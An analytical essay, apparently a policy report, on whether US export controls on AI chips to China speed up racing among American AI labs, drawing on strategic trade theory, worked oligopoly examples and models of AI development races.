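# Do technology controls aimed at foreign rivals speed up the race among AI developers at home?

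## The controls and the question they raise

Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the machines that make them and, since November 2026, chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. These rules are denial controls, meaning government rules that keep a technology from a foreign rival. Their stated aim is national security. But holding back a foreign competitor may also affect competition among the home labs, the handful of American companies trying to build the most capable AI models. It is not obvious whether the controls would lead these labs to push each other harder or less hard.

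One view is that a longer lead over China would ease the pressure on AI developers to race each other at home. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds dated 2 December 2026, traces this view to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and to other supporters of strict controls. The view assumes that AI systems may soon build their own successors without human help. If that prospect is dangerous enough to justify slowing development, according to this view, the United States can safely slow down only when China does too.

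Controls could instead make the protected labs race harder. If Chinese developers are kept behind, the lab that wins at home would also win most of the world market, and its strongest rivals for that market would be the other domestic labs. Protection may also bring in the money labs need to compete.

Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, the best-known critic of tighter controls, makes neither argument. According to Rhodium Group, he argues that controls hasten China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep Chinese firms dependent on American compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models). Much of the public debate likewise concerns what the controls do to China, with little attention to rivalry among the American labs.

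### What the controls cover

Denial is possible because so few companies operate at each stage of the supply chain. At the top are the makers of chipmaking tools: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. The United States, Europe and Japan create 89% of the value in that market, according to *Beyond Chips*, a review of the controls by the policy institute American Action Forum. Foundries, above all TSMC in Taiwan, use the tools to make chips that other companies design. At the end of 2025, chips designed by Nvidia accounted for 67% of the world's AI computing capacity, Google's for 18% and Amazon's for 11%, while China's Huawei had a small but growing share. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle then fill data centres with chips and rent out the capacity.

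The home labs are the customers at the end of this chain: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Google is a chip designer, a cloud company and a lab, so a gain that moves from "the chip makers" to "the labs" may stay within Google. The controlled rivals, the foreign developers Washington aims the rules at, are mainly Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

The government intervenes in the chain at three points. It requires licences to sell chips above certain performance levels to China, and refuses licences for the best chips. It also restricts sales of chipmaking tools, together with the Netherlands and Japan, so that China cannot easily make equivalent chips itself. The newest controls cover remote access. Until recently, a Chinese lab that could not import a chip could rent the same chip in Malaysia and train its model over the internet.

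The labs also impose restrictions of their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the trained parameters of their leading models private, and their terms forbid customers to use the outputs to build a competing model, mainly to prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. These terms are business decisions, not denial controls, and they protect Anthropic from OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, relays a CNBC report that tighter chip access and limits on distillation could together widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027. If the gap widens, the chip rules will be only part of the reason.

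In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Officials were concerned about the models' hacking abilities and a reported way around their safeguards. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had removed the limits after a review. For those weeks, the export control restricted one American lab while its domestic competitors could keep selling their models.

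### From October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022. It tightened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military. The changes took effect on 17 November 2023, and from then on exporters also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China, wherever the company's data centre was. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made goods, including chipmaking tools, that depend on American technology.

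US export controls changed several times in 2025. On 15 January, in its last days, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covered the parameters of some advanced closed models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. That spring it also halted sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it reversed that decision in the summer.

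At the end of September, BIS extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to foreign affiliates at least half owned by a listed company. This "Affiliates Rule" was in force for about six weeks before a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. In return, China suspended its own export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

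The largest loosening followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its best. The terms include a 25% payment to the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the legal standard on 15 January 2026, so that officials would judge applications for H200-class chips case by case instead of presuming denial. In BIS's announcement of the rule, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

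Policy then changed direction again. On 31 May 2026, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China still applied. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had given these companies a way to obtain chips, and outsiders could not tell how many they had obtained in the year since.

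The rule on remote access went on public display on 16 November 2026 and took legal effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny cluster compared with those used for frontier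 training. Linked data centres count together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer across sites. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The same rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model parameters. It also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted qualifying buyers with American headquarters. A rule aimed at China therefore benefits American cloud companies, which can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

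At the start of December 2026, Nvidia may not sell its leading Blackwell chips to China, may sell the H200 under licence, and needs permission to supply large overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms. But its interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping even licensed chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, adds that the company has left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast.

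Congress may go further. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Korea Times, 2026) lists bills that would give Congress more say over chip exports and require companies to track their chips. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding such measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of them would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the package.

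### Rent, racing and other terms

A rent is profit above what a firm needs to stay in the business. Suppose a lab needs a profit of $2 on each subscription but earns $5 because a Chinese service that would have undercut it cannot get enough chips. The extra $3 is rent. Incidence refers to who ends up with a gain or a loss. If the lab's cloud supplier sees the strong demand and raises its charges by $2 per subscription, the lab keeps $1 of the rent and the supplier gets the other $2.

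A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, in months or in compute. If one lab releases a model in January and another matches it in May, the lead is four months. Rhodium Group measures the national lead as the ratio of American to Chinese compute. It estimates that robust enforcement would raise the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 12, whereas a deal that let Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies would lower the ratio to 5 or 3 by 2030. A control could double that ratio without changing OpenAI's lead over Anthropic.

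The safety share is the part of a lab's compute, staff or money that it uses to make its models less dangerous. A lab that uses 50 of its 1,000 chips for this has a share of 5%. If it grows to 2,000 chips and uses 80 for safety, the share falls to 4% even though the safety team has 30 more chips. Which matters more, the share or the number of safety chips, depends on whether larger models need more safety work.

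Racing is harder to pin down. It means developing capabilities faster than the labs would choose if they decided together. Two labs race if each would like three more months of testing, and each releases now because it expects the other to. A lab that doubles its spending because its customers have doubled need not be racing at all, since it might have done the same under an agreement with every competitor. The difference shows up in some invented figures, with spending standing in for speed:

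| Situation | What each lab spends | What the labs would choose together | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the control | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After it, if the protected market grows | 130 | 115 | 15 |
| After it, if China falls back and the labs carry on | 100 | 60 | 40 |

In the middle row, investment rises by 30% and racing falls. In the last row, investment stays the same but racing doubles, because labs with no foreign rival close behind would jointly prefer to go more slowly, but competition at home stops them. Spending is easy to observe, but evidence of what the labs would jointly choose has to come from indirect signs, such as shortened tests or leaders who say they would slow down if others did.

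The definition is also awkward because racing can rise even when every lab slows down. If spending in the last row had fallen to 90, racing would still have risen to 30. Assessing danger therefore requires tracking the pace itself as well as the gap between the pace and the joint choice.

### Two chains of cause and effect

The claim that controls speed up the race at home has five links.

1. Denial creates a rent. Chinese labs short of compute serve fewer customers, and chips that cannot go to China may become cheaper for American buyers. This fails if Chinese labs find enough compute anyway, or if their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep prices low.
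2. The rent reaches the labs. Chip designers, foundries, cloud companies, customers or the state may take it first.
3. The labs put it into capabilities. They could also pay shareholders or cut prices, and investors might have financed the same work without any rent.
4. The extra investment is racing in the sense above, and not just a response to demand.
5. Safety effort suffers, or the labs find it harder to agree on pacing, that is, on deliberately slowing capability work so that safety work can keep up.

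If each link in this chain had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold only about one time in six. But some links may be unnecessary. A lab with no profits can still spend if investors expect it to win a prize later, so the belief that controls will protect the winner could speed up a race before any rent exists.

The opposing argument, that controls ease the race at home, has fewer steps. Controls slow the Chinese labs and extend the American lead, so American labs and their government worry less about being overtaken. They can then spend longer on testing, put more resources into safety and agree on a pace of development without losing the lead to China. This argument depends on which competitors the labs are responding to. If Anthropic times its releases by OpenAI's, a longer lead over DeepSeek changes very little.

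The case for relief also contains a tension. Rhodium Group describes supporters of strict controls who hold that America has a limited window in which to use its compute lead. That is a reason to hurry, and time spent extending the lead cannot also be spent slowing down.

Both chains could operate at once, making labs less afraid of China and more afraid of their domestic rivals. If relief dominates, tighter controls should lead to longer testing, slower releases and a larger share of resources for safety, and looser controls should have the opposite effects. If rents dominate, tighter controls should lead the labs that gain from protection to spend more and race each other faster. The reversals since 2025 provide several dates for testing these predictions, but they are poor experiments because companies often saw the changes coming and AI investment was climbing steeply for other reasons.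 No study has yet measured either chain from end to end.

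## What strategic trade theory says about who gains

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how a government can shift profits from foreign companies to domestic ones. Their work bears on whether a denial control creates a rent and which companies receive it. Aircraft, memory chips and frontier AI models each come from an oligopoly, an industry with so few firms that one firm's profit depends directly on what the others do. Older trade theory fits these industries badly because it mostly assumed so many competing sellers that no firm earned a rent, which left governments nothing to shift.

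In their dictionary article *strategic trade policy*, Spencer and Brander (2008), who helped found the field, use the term for any trade policy that changes the outcome of this interaction between firms. "Strategic" refers to the interaction, not to military importance. Washington could restrict chips purely for national security and still shift profits among AI developers.

### How a government can shift profits

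In Brander and Spencer's best-known model, from 1985, one home firm and one foreign firm sell the same product in a third country. Each chooses how much to sell and takes the other's quantity as given, which economists call Cournot competition. Suppose the price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold, and a unit costs each firm 20 to make. Each firm then sells 26.7 units at a price of 46.7 and makes a profit of 711.

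The home firm would earn more if it could commit to selling 40 units. The foreign firm's best reply would be to sell only 20, and the home firm would earn 800. But the foreign firm wouldn't believe the promise, because it can work out in advance that once it had cut back to 20, the home firm could earn 900 by selling 30 instead. A government can make the promise believable by paying the home firm 20 for every unit it exports, because selling 40 is then in the firm's interest. The firm's profit rises by 889, taxpayers spend 800, and the country gains 89 at the foreign firm's expense.

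The payoff can be much larger when a market has room for only one producer. In Spencer and Brander's illustration, Boeing or Airbus would earn 50 by building a certain aircraft alone, but each would lose 5 if both built it. If Europe commits to paying Airbus 6, Airbus will build the aircraft even if Boeing does too, so Boeing stays out. If Boeing would otherwise have taken the market, Europe gains 50 after the cost of the subsidy. But the American government has the same incentive. In another illustration, each country earns 25 if neither subsidises its firm and only 10 if both do, but a country that stopped subsidising while the other continued would earn 5.

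The argument requires the government to commit to a policy before the firms decide, and the firms to believe that the policy will last. American chip policy meets these conditions poorly. After reversals like the one over the H20, a lab signing a contract for a data centre that will take two years to build cannot count on the current controls lasting until it is finished.

Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, added an earlier stage in which the firms choose how much to spend on research that lowers their unit costs. A firm with lower costs will want to sell more, and its rival, seeing this, plans to sell less. Research therefore benefits a firm by reducing both its own costs and its rival's sales. Because of the second benefit, both firms do more research than would minimise the total cost of what they produce. A subsidy for the home firm's research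 increases that research and, in the usual case, leads the foreign firm to do less.

When both governments subsidise research and the firms are alike, both countries end up worse off, though customers elsewhere gain from lower prices. The two countries' combined gains would be greatest if they taxed research instead. The situation is close to a race, since both firms would earn more if both held back. But the firms in this model waste only money, because the model includes no accidents and no safety work that a hurried firm might neglect.

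A government can also protect its firm's home market. Krugman (1986), in *Industrial Organization and International Trade*, summarises a model he published in 1984, in which two firms sell in each other's countries and each firm's cost of making one more unit falls as it makes more. If the home government shelters its firm from imports, the home firm sells more and its costs fall, while the foreign firm sells less and its costs rise. The home firm then also sells more in the foreign market, where it has no protection. The same happens if costs fall through research or experience. Leahy (1993) found that this effect on exports is stronger in the long run, when firms have time to adjust their research and capacity.

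AI labs could benefit in this way, since a lab with more customers has more reason to make its models cheaper to run. But Krugman's model applies at least as well to Chinese chip makers, and in their case it suggests that the controls help the rivals they target. A US ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China shelters Huawei's home market much as a Chinese import ban would. Richard Baldwin and Krugman simulated the market for an early generation of memory chips and found that Japanese producers could not have competed even at home if Japan had opened its market. In the simulation, the closed market turned them into exporters but left Japan worse off overall, because their costs were inherently higher than those of their American rivals. Krugman was cautious about such simulations and compared them to numerical examples.

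### Raising a rival's costs

The closest match to a denial control comes from antitrust economics. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, observe that a firm would rather compete with high-cost firms than with low-cost ones. A firm that cuts its prices to hurt competitors loses money now in the hope of profits later. If it raises their costs instead, it need not lose money first, because they quickly cut their output and it can raise its price or market share at once. It profits even if they never leave the market.

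A firm can raise a rival's costs by getting suppliers to refuse the rival something it needs. *Exclusion and Antitrust* recounts the allegation that Alcoa, the American aluminium company, contracted with electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from competing producers. Alcoa allegedly bought no electricity from these utilities, but paid them to keep its rivals' costs high so that it could charge more for aluminium. Chips are to an AI lab roughly what electricity was to an aluminium smelter. Under the chip controls, though, the government withholds the chips, and the home labs pay nothing for it.

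Under Salop and Scheffman's test, the strategy is profitable when it raises the price the firm can charge for its existing output by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. The price rises most when customers have no good substitute and will not buy less.

Open-weight models make this test harder for the home labs to pass. Once a Chinese lab has released such a model, an American cloud company can run it on American chips, which the controls don't restrict. The controls can raise the cost of developing the next Chinese model and of serving customers from data centres in China. But they have little effect on the cost of serving an existing open-weight model from American data centres, so the price of that service need not rise.

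Other economists doubt the theory has much practical use. Coate and Kleit, in a Federal Trade Commission working paper, accept that raising rivals' costs can work in principle, but find that the facts of two well-known cases do not meet the theory's requirements. Their doubts probably matter less here than in an ordinary antitrust case, because a private firm has to persuade its suppliers to refuse sales to rivals and then keep to the agreement, whereas a government can make those sales illegal.

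### A worked example with two home labs

Most of these models have one firm in each country, so they cannot show what happens between home firms. If two home labs compete with one foreign lab, with the same demand, P = 100 − Q, and the same unit cost of 20, each of the three sells 20 and earns 400. If denial raises the foreign lab's unit cost to 40 by forcing it to use poorer chips, each home lab sells 25 and earns 625. If denial shuts the foreign lab out altogether, each home lab sells 26.7 and earns 711.

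| | No control | Foreign lab's cost rises to 40 | Foreign lab shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 40 | 45 | 46.7 |
| Sales of each home lab | 20 | 25 | 26.7 |
| Profit of each home lab | 400 | 625 | 711 |
| Profit of the foreign lab | 400 | 25 | 0 |
| Gain to a home lab from cutting its own unit cost | 30 | 37.5 | 35.6 |
| Resulting loss to the other home lab | 10 | 12.5 | 17.8 |
| Gain to the two home labs together | 20 | 25 | 17.8 |

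The last three rows give the effect of a small cut in one lab's cost, per unit of the cut. Lower cost stands in for any research that gives customers more for their money.

Without a control, a home lab that cuts its costs gains 30. It saves 20 directly on the 20 units it sells, and gains another 10 because both rivals respond by selling less, which holds up the price. Partial denial increases these parts to 25 and 12.5, since the home lab sells more. Full exclusion raises the direct saving to 26.7, but the other part drops to 8.9 because only one rival is left to reduce its sales in response. The incentive to invest is therefore highest under partial denial, at 37.5, and slightly lower under full exclusion, at 35.6. With n firms in the market, the gain is 2n/(n + 1) times the lab's sales, or 1.5 times with three firms and 1.33 times with two. The foreign lab's incentive to cut its costs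 falls from 30 to 7.5 under partial denial.

Part of one home lab's gain comes at the other's expense. Labs that decide separately how much research to do ignore that loss, which they would subtract if they decided together. The gap between the separate and joint incentives grows from 10 to 12.5 to 17.8 as denial tightens. Between partial denial and full exclusion, each lab's own incentive barely falls, but the joint incentive drops from 25 to 17.8. Tighter denial therefore makes racing more likely in this example, even where it slightly reduces each lab's incentive to invest.

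Consider a research project that costs 35 and lowers a lab's unit cost from 20 to 19. Without a control, the project would bring in about 31, so neither home lab undertakes it. Under partial denial it would bring in about 38, so each lab goes ahead whatever the other does. The control therefore starts a race that leaves both labs worse off than if neither had invested, with each earning 615 after paying for the project instead of 625.

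With a cheaper project, a control can have the opposite effect. If the same improvement costs 22, both home labs undertake it even without a control, and each ends up with 398 instead of 400. Under partial denial, the same work leaves each with 628 instead of 625, so it is no longer racing, because the labs would have chosen the investment together. Under full exclusion it is racing again, and each lab ends up with 707 instead of 711. Whether a control adds to racing can therefore depend on the cost of the next step in research. These figures hold the foreign lab's own research fixed, and letting it vary would complicate matters further.

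### Windfalls and incentives

In the example, partial denial raises a home lab's profit by 225 and raises the return on cutting costs from 30 to 37.5. These two changes affect investment in different ways.

The 225 is a windfall, which the lab receives whether or not it does more research. The windfall alone would not make it worth doing a project that costs 35 and brings in 31. The lab would do better to pay the money to its shareholders. A project that costs 28 and brings in 31 was worth doing before the windfall, and the lab could have borrowed or sold shares to pay for it. The windfall makes a difference only if the lab was short of money, for instance because investors could not judge whether the research would work.

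A higher return on the next unit of effort changes a lab's plans even if it has unlimited funds. Spencer and Brander's 1983 paper separates this effect from funding. In their model, a country gains from a larger share of a profitable industry, and this gain does not depend on capital markets working badly.

If windfalls drive investment, AI labs should spend more when the money arrives, with the largest increases at labs that were short of cash. If expected returns drive it, spending should rise once labs expect a control to last, and rise most at those that compete directly with Chinese models. Studies of what companies do with unexpected cash can test only the windfall explanation.

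A lab whose leaders care more about being first than about profit would blur the distinction. Such a lab is in effect short of money however much it has, because it always has another training run it would like to pay for, and it will put almost any extra money into research.

### Who pays for a chip ban

Taxpayers pay for a subsidy, but much of the cost of a chip ban falls on the home chip maker, which loses a customer. Suppose a home company in the example supplies chips to all three labs and earns 10 on the chips behind each unit they sell. Before the ban, the labs sell 60 units in total and the chip maker earns 600. If the ban forces the foreign lab to switch to inferior chips from its own country, the chip maker supplies only the home labs' 50 units and earns 500. The two home labs together gain 450, and their customers pay 45 instead of 40.

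The home labs may also gain because chips that cannot be exported become cheaper at home. If this lowers the home labs' unit cost from 20 to 18, each earns 676 instead of 625, while the chip maker's profit falls further, to 416. That result assumes the chip maker has chips to spare. If American customers were already waiting for every chip it could make, it could sell them the chips China would have bought and lose little.

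The labs' own costs could also rise, for example if the chip maker spread its expenses over fewer sales and charged more. In the example, the home labs' unit cost could rise from 20 to 30 without leaving them worse off than before the control. The labs could also lose out more gradually, because a chip maker with less revenue may do less of the research they depend on. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites one analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that warns of this, and another that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms.

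On this reasoning, chip makers should oppose the controls and home labs should support them. Nvidia has opposed them and Anthropic has supported them, though both also give reasons unrelated to their profits. Google both makes chips and develops models, so it would weigh one effect against the other. A control can also hurt a home lab. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the June 2026 licence requirement for Anthropic's own models, under which Anthropic lost foreign customers.

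An outright ban may not be the most profitable policy for the country that makes the chips. In *Vertical Foreclosure and International Trade Policy*, Spencer and Jones (1989) study a country that makes both a key input and the finished product, and sells the input to a foreign competitor. They find that the country may do best by taxing exports of both, with a higher tax on the finished product, to shift sales towards the input, which is more profitable. Applied to AI, this would mean earning more from selling China expensive chips than from competing with it to sell AI services. The 25% payment attached to the H200 licences looks something like such a tax. It raises Chinese labs' costs, gives the state part of the rent, and lets Nvidia keep a customer if it chooses to ship.

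Spencer and Jones (1992) note in *Trade and Protection in Vertically Related Markets* that firms, like governments, restrict exports of a key input to strengthen their position in the finished product. According to the paper's abstract, a supplier that competes with its own customer generally charges that customer more than an independent monopolist would, and may cut it off. Google would have this motive with any rival lab that wanted its chips, including an American one.

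### Why the gains may not last

The case for subsidies is fragile because it depends on how firms compete. *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (Eaton and Grossman, 1986) shows that the best policy generally changes from a subsidy to a tax when firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities. A firm that competes on price wants its rival to charge more. An export tax helps because it commits the home firm to a higher price, which leads the foreign firm to raise its own.

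The best policy also depends on the number of home firms, because several home firms undercut one another abroad and a tax restrains them. With two home labs and one foreign lab, as in the example, this reason for a tax exactly offsets the reason for a subsidy, and neither policy raises the home labs' combined profit net of the payment. With three home labs, a tax would be better. In a later survey, *Strategic Trade Policy*, Brander (1995) acknowledges that slight changes to a model can lead to strikingly different advice.

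This objection applies less to denial. A foreign lab with higher costs will sell less or charge more, and either response usually helps the home labs. But price competition can still remove the rent. If all three labs sold interchangeable services, had spare capacity and competed on price, each would charge 20 and earn nothing. Raising the foreign lab's cost to 40 would not help the two home labs, because they would still undercut each other down to 20. If there were only one home lab, the same control would let it charge almost 40 and earn about 1,200.

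AI lies between these cases. Labs post their prices and many customers can switch, which points towards price competition. But the models differ, and no lab can serve more customers than its compute allows, which makes the market more like one in which firms choose quantities. The extra profit home labs earn when foreign rivals are denied technology should be largest when capacity is scarce, and should shrink if the home labs build more capacity than they can use.

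High profits may also attract new firms. Krugman reports work by Ignatius Horstmann and James Markusen in which free entry uses up the whole benefit of an export subsidy. The same can happen with denial. If a third home lab enters the example after the foreign lab's cost has risen to 40, the foreign lab sells nothing, and each home lab is back to selling 20 and earning 400. Each still gains 30 from cutting its costs, as it did before the control, but the combined loss to the other home labs rises from 10 to 20. Entry has therefore eliminated the rent and doubled the gap between what each lab wants to do and what the home labs would choose together.

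Labs may also lose the rent to their own suppliers as they compete for researchers and chips. Avinash Dixit and Gene Grossman, in another of the papers Krugman discusses, modelled several industries that all need scientists from the same limited pool. In their model, a subsidy that helps one industry expand forces the others to contract. If American labs likewise compete for a fixed number of researchers, higher returns may go largely into researchers' pay, with little increase in the total amount of research. The supply of researchers and chips can grow more over several years than over a few months, so the labs might see higher costs first and faster progress later.

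Other governments can respond too. If Beijing cared only about profits in the example, it would pay its lab a subsidy of 6.7 per unit, which would offset a third of the extra cost and reduce each home lab's profit from 625 to 544. If it wanted a strong AI industry for its own sake and offset the entire extra cost of 20 per unit, each home lab's profit would return to 400. China can also withhold inputs that American companies need, such as rare earths.

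Finally, high profits are not always rents. In a model by Dixit that Krugman also describes, firms race to develop a technology without knowing which will succeed. The winners then look unusually profitable, but their profits only offset what the losers spent, so a government has no excess profit to capture for its own firms. If AI development is like this, the leading lab's profits are a poor measure of how much a control has added to the labs' returns. That also depends on what the losing labs spent and on how each lab's chance of winning changes when a foreign competitor falls behind.

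## What models of technology races predict

In a race model, unlike in the trade models, a competitor's effort depends on how far ahead or behind it is. A denial control sets the foreign competitor back, which usually eases the pressure on the others, but it may also enlarge the prize, the extra profit or power that goes to the leader.

### Level competitors try hardest

Economists first built these models for firms competing to win a patent. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models two competitors who respond to each other's position while progress is uncertain. The leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reports similar results for a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

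On this reasoning, a chip ban that sets a Chinese lab back a year should let both it and the leading American lab ease off if the two were level before the ban, but it changes little if the Chinese lab was already far behind. In compute, at least, Rhodium Group estimates that China is far behind even without stricter enforcement. A ban could also increase effort at home, for instance if it made chips cheaper and so helped a lagging American lab catch up with the leader.

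Laboratory tests give the theory mixed support. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, an experiment with randomly paired players, tied players invested most, leaders less, and followers least. *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo's test of the Harris and Vickers model, found that investment mostly did not vary with the gap between players in the way the model predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers, unless the followers were far behind.

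An AI lab can also gain time by skipping safety work, and a follower may behave quite differently when that is an option. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race.

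The researchers found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, though they had expected safer play at 90%. Players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players chose Unsafe more often just after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind.

The result about falling behind is less certain than the other. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. If the result holds for AI labs, denying a rival technology would make the home leader more careful and the rival more reckless.

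### Cutting safety to stay ahead

A lot of later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

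A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it accepted defeat, where e is the enmity between the teams. Accepting defeat is better as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead would double its safety to 0.4.

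In this model, only the gap between the top two teams affects the danger. If both are American and a Chinese lab is third, pushing the Chinese lab further back does not change it. But suppose the Chinese lab is second, 0.05 behind the leader, and the next American lab is 0.1 behind the leader. Removing the Chinese lab then doubles the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.2.

A larger prize could undo this, because e also reflects how much a team loses by not coming first. If protection from foreign competition raised e from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall back to 0.1.

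If the teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, the number of teams matters instead. With e = 1 and capabilities that vary over the same range as safety, going from four teams to three lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 67%. When the teams know everyone's capabilities, the same change lowers it from 80% to 75%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams were safest when they knew nobody's capabilities.

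### Gan's racing hurdle

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds calendar time, so that one can ask how large a reduction in danger would persuade labs to accept a month's delay. The model follows the labs through a takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its compute into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. More capability research shortens the period, which leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

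A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's potential gains. Otherwise, each lab has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces it. Labs that choose separately settle at the pace where the value of a month equals the racing hurdle:

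Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main case |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Discount rate: how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later | 0.25% a month |
| κ | Contest sensitivity: how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of the prize | 0.075 a month |
| Π | The prize for the lab that wins the contest | 3B |
| B | What each lab's business is worth without the prize | The unit for the prize |

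The fraction Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and it equals one half in the main case. When κ is 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

The formula comes from the tradeoff each lab faces. In a race among three labs, arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a lab because its payoff comes sooner, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize improve. The lab weighs this total gain of 2.75% against the danger its own haste adds, which is a third of what all three would add by hurrying together. It therefore keeps speeding up until a month of haste by all three would add three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, to the cumulative hazard.

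That is a high bar. If the labs had a 25% chance of getting through the period safely, they would refuse a month's delay unless it raised that chance to about 27%. The bar would be only 0.25% for a rule that bound every lab, because no lab would gain on another by hurrying and the rule would take all the danger into account.

| | Hurdle, per month | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
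|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule would bring. Audits without a speed limit, like those in the White House accord of September 2026, do not change the hurdle.

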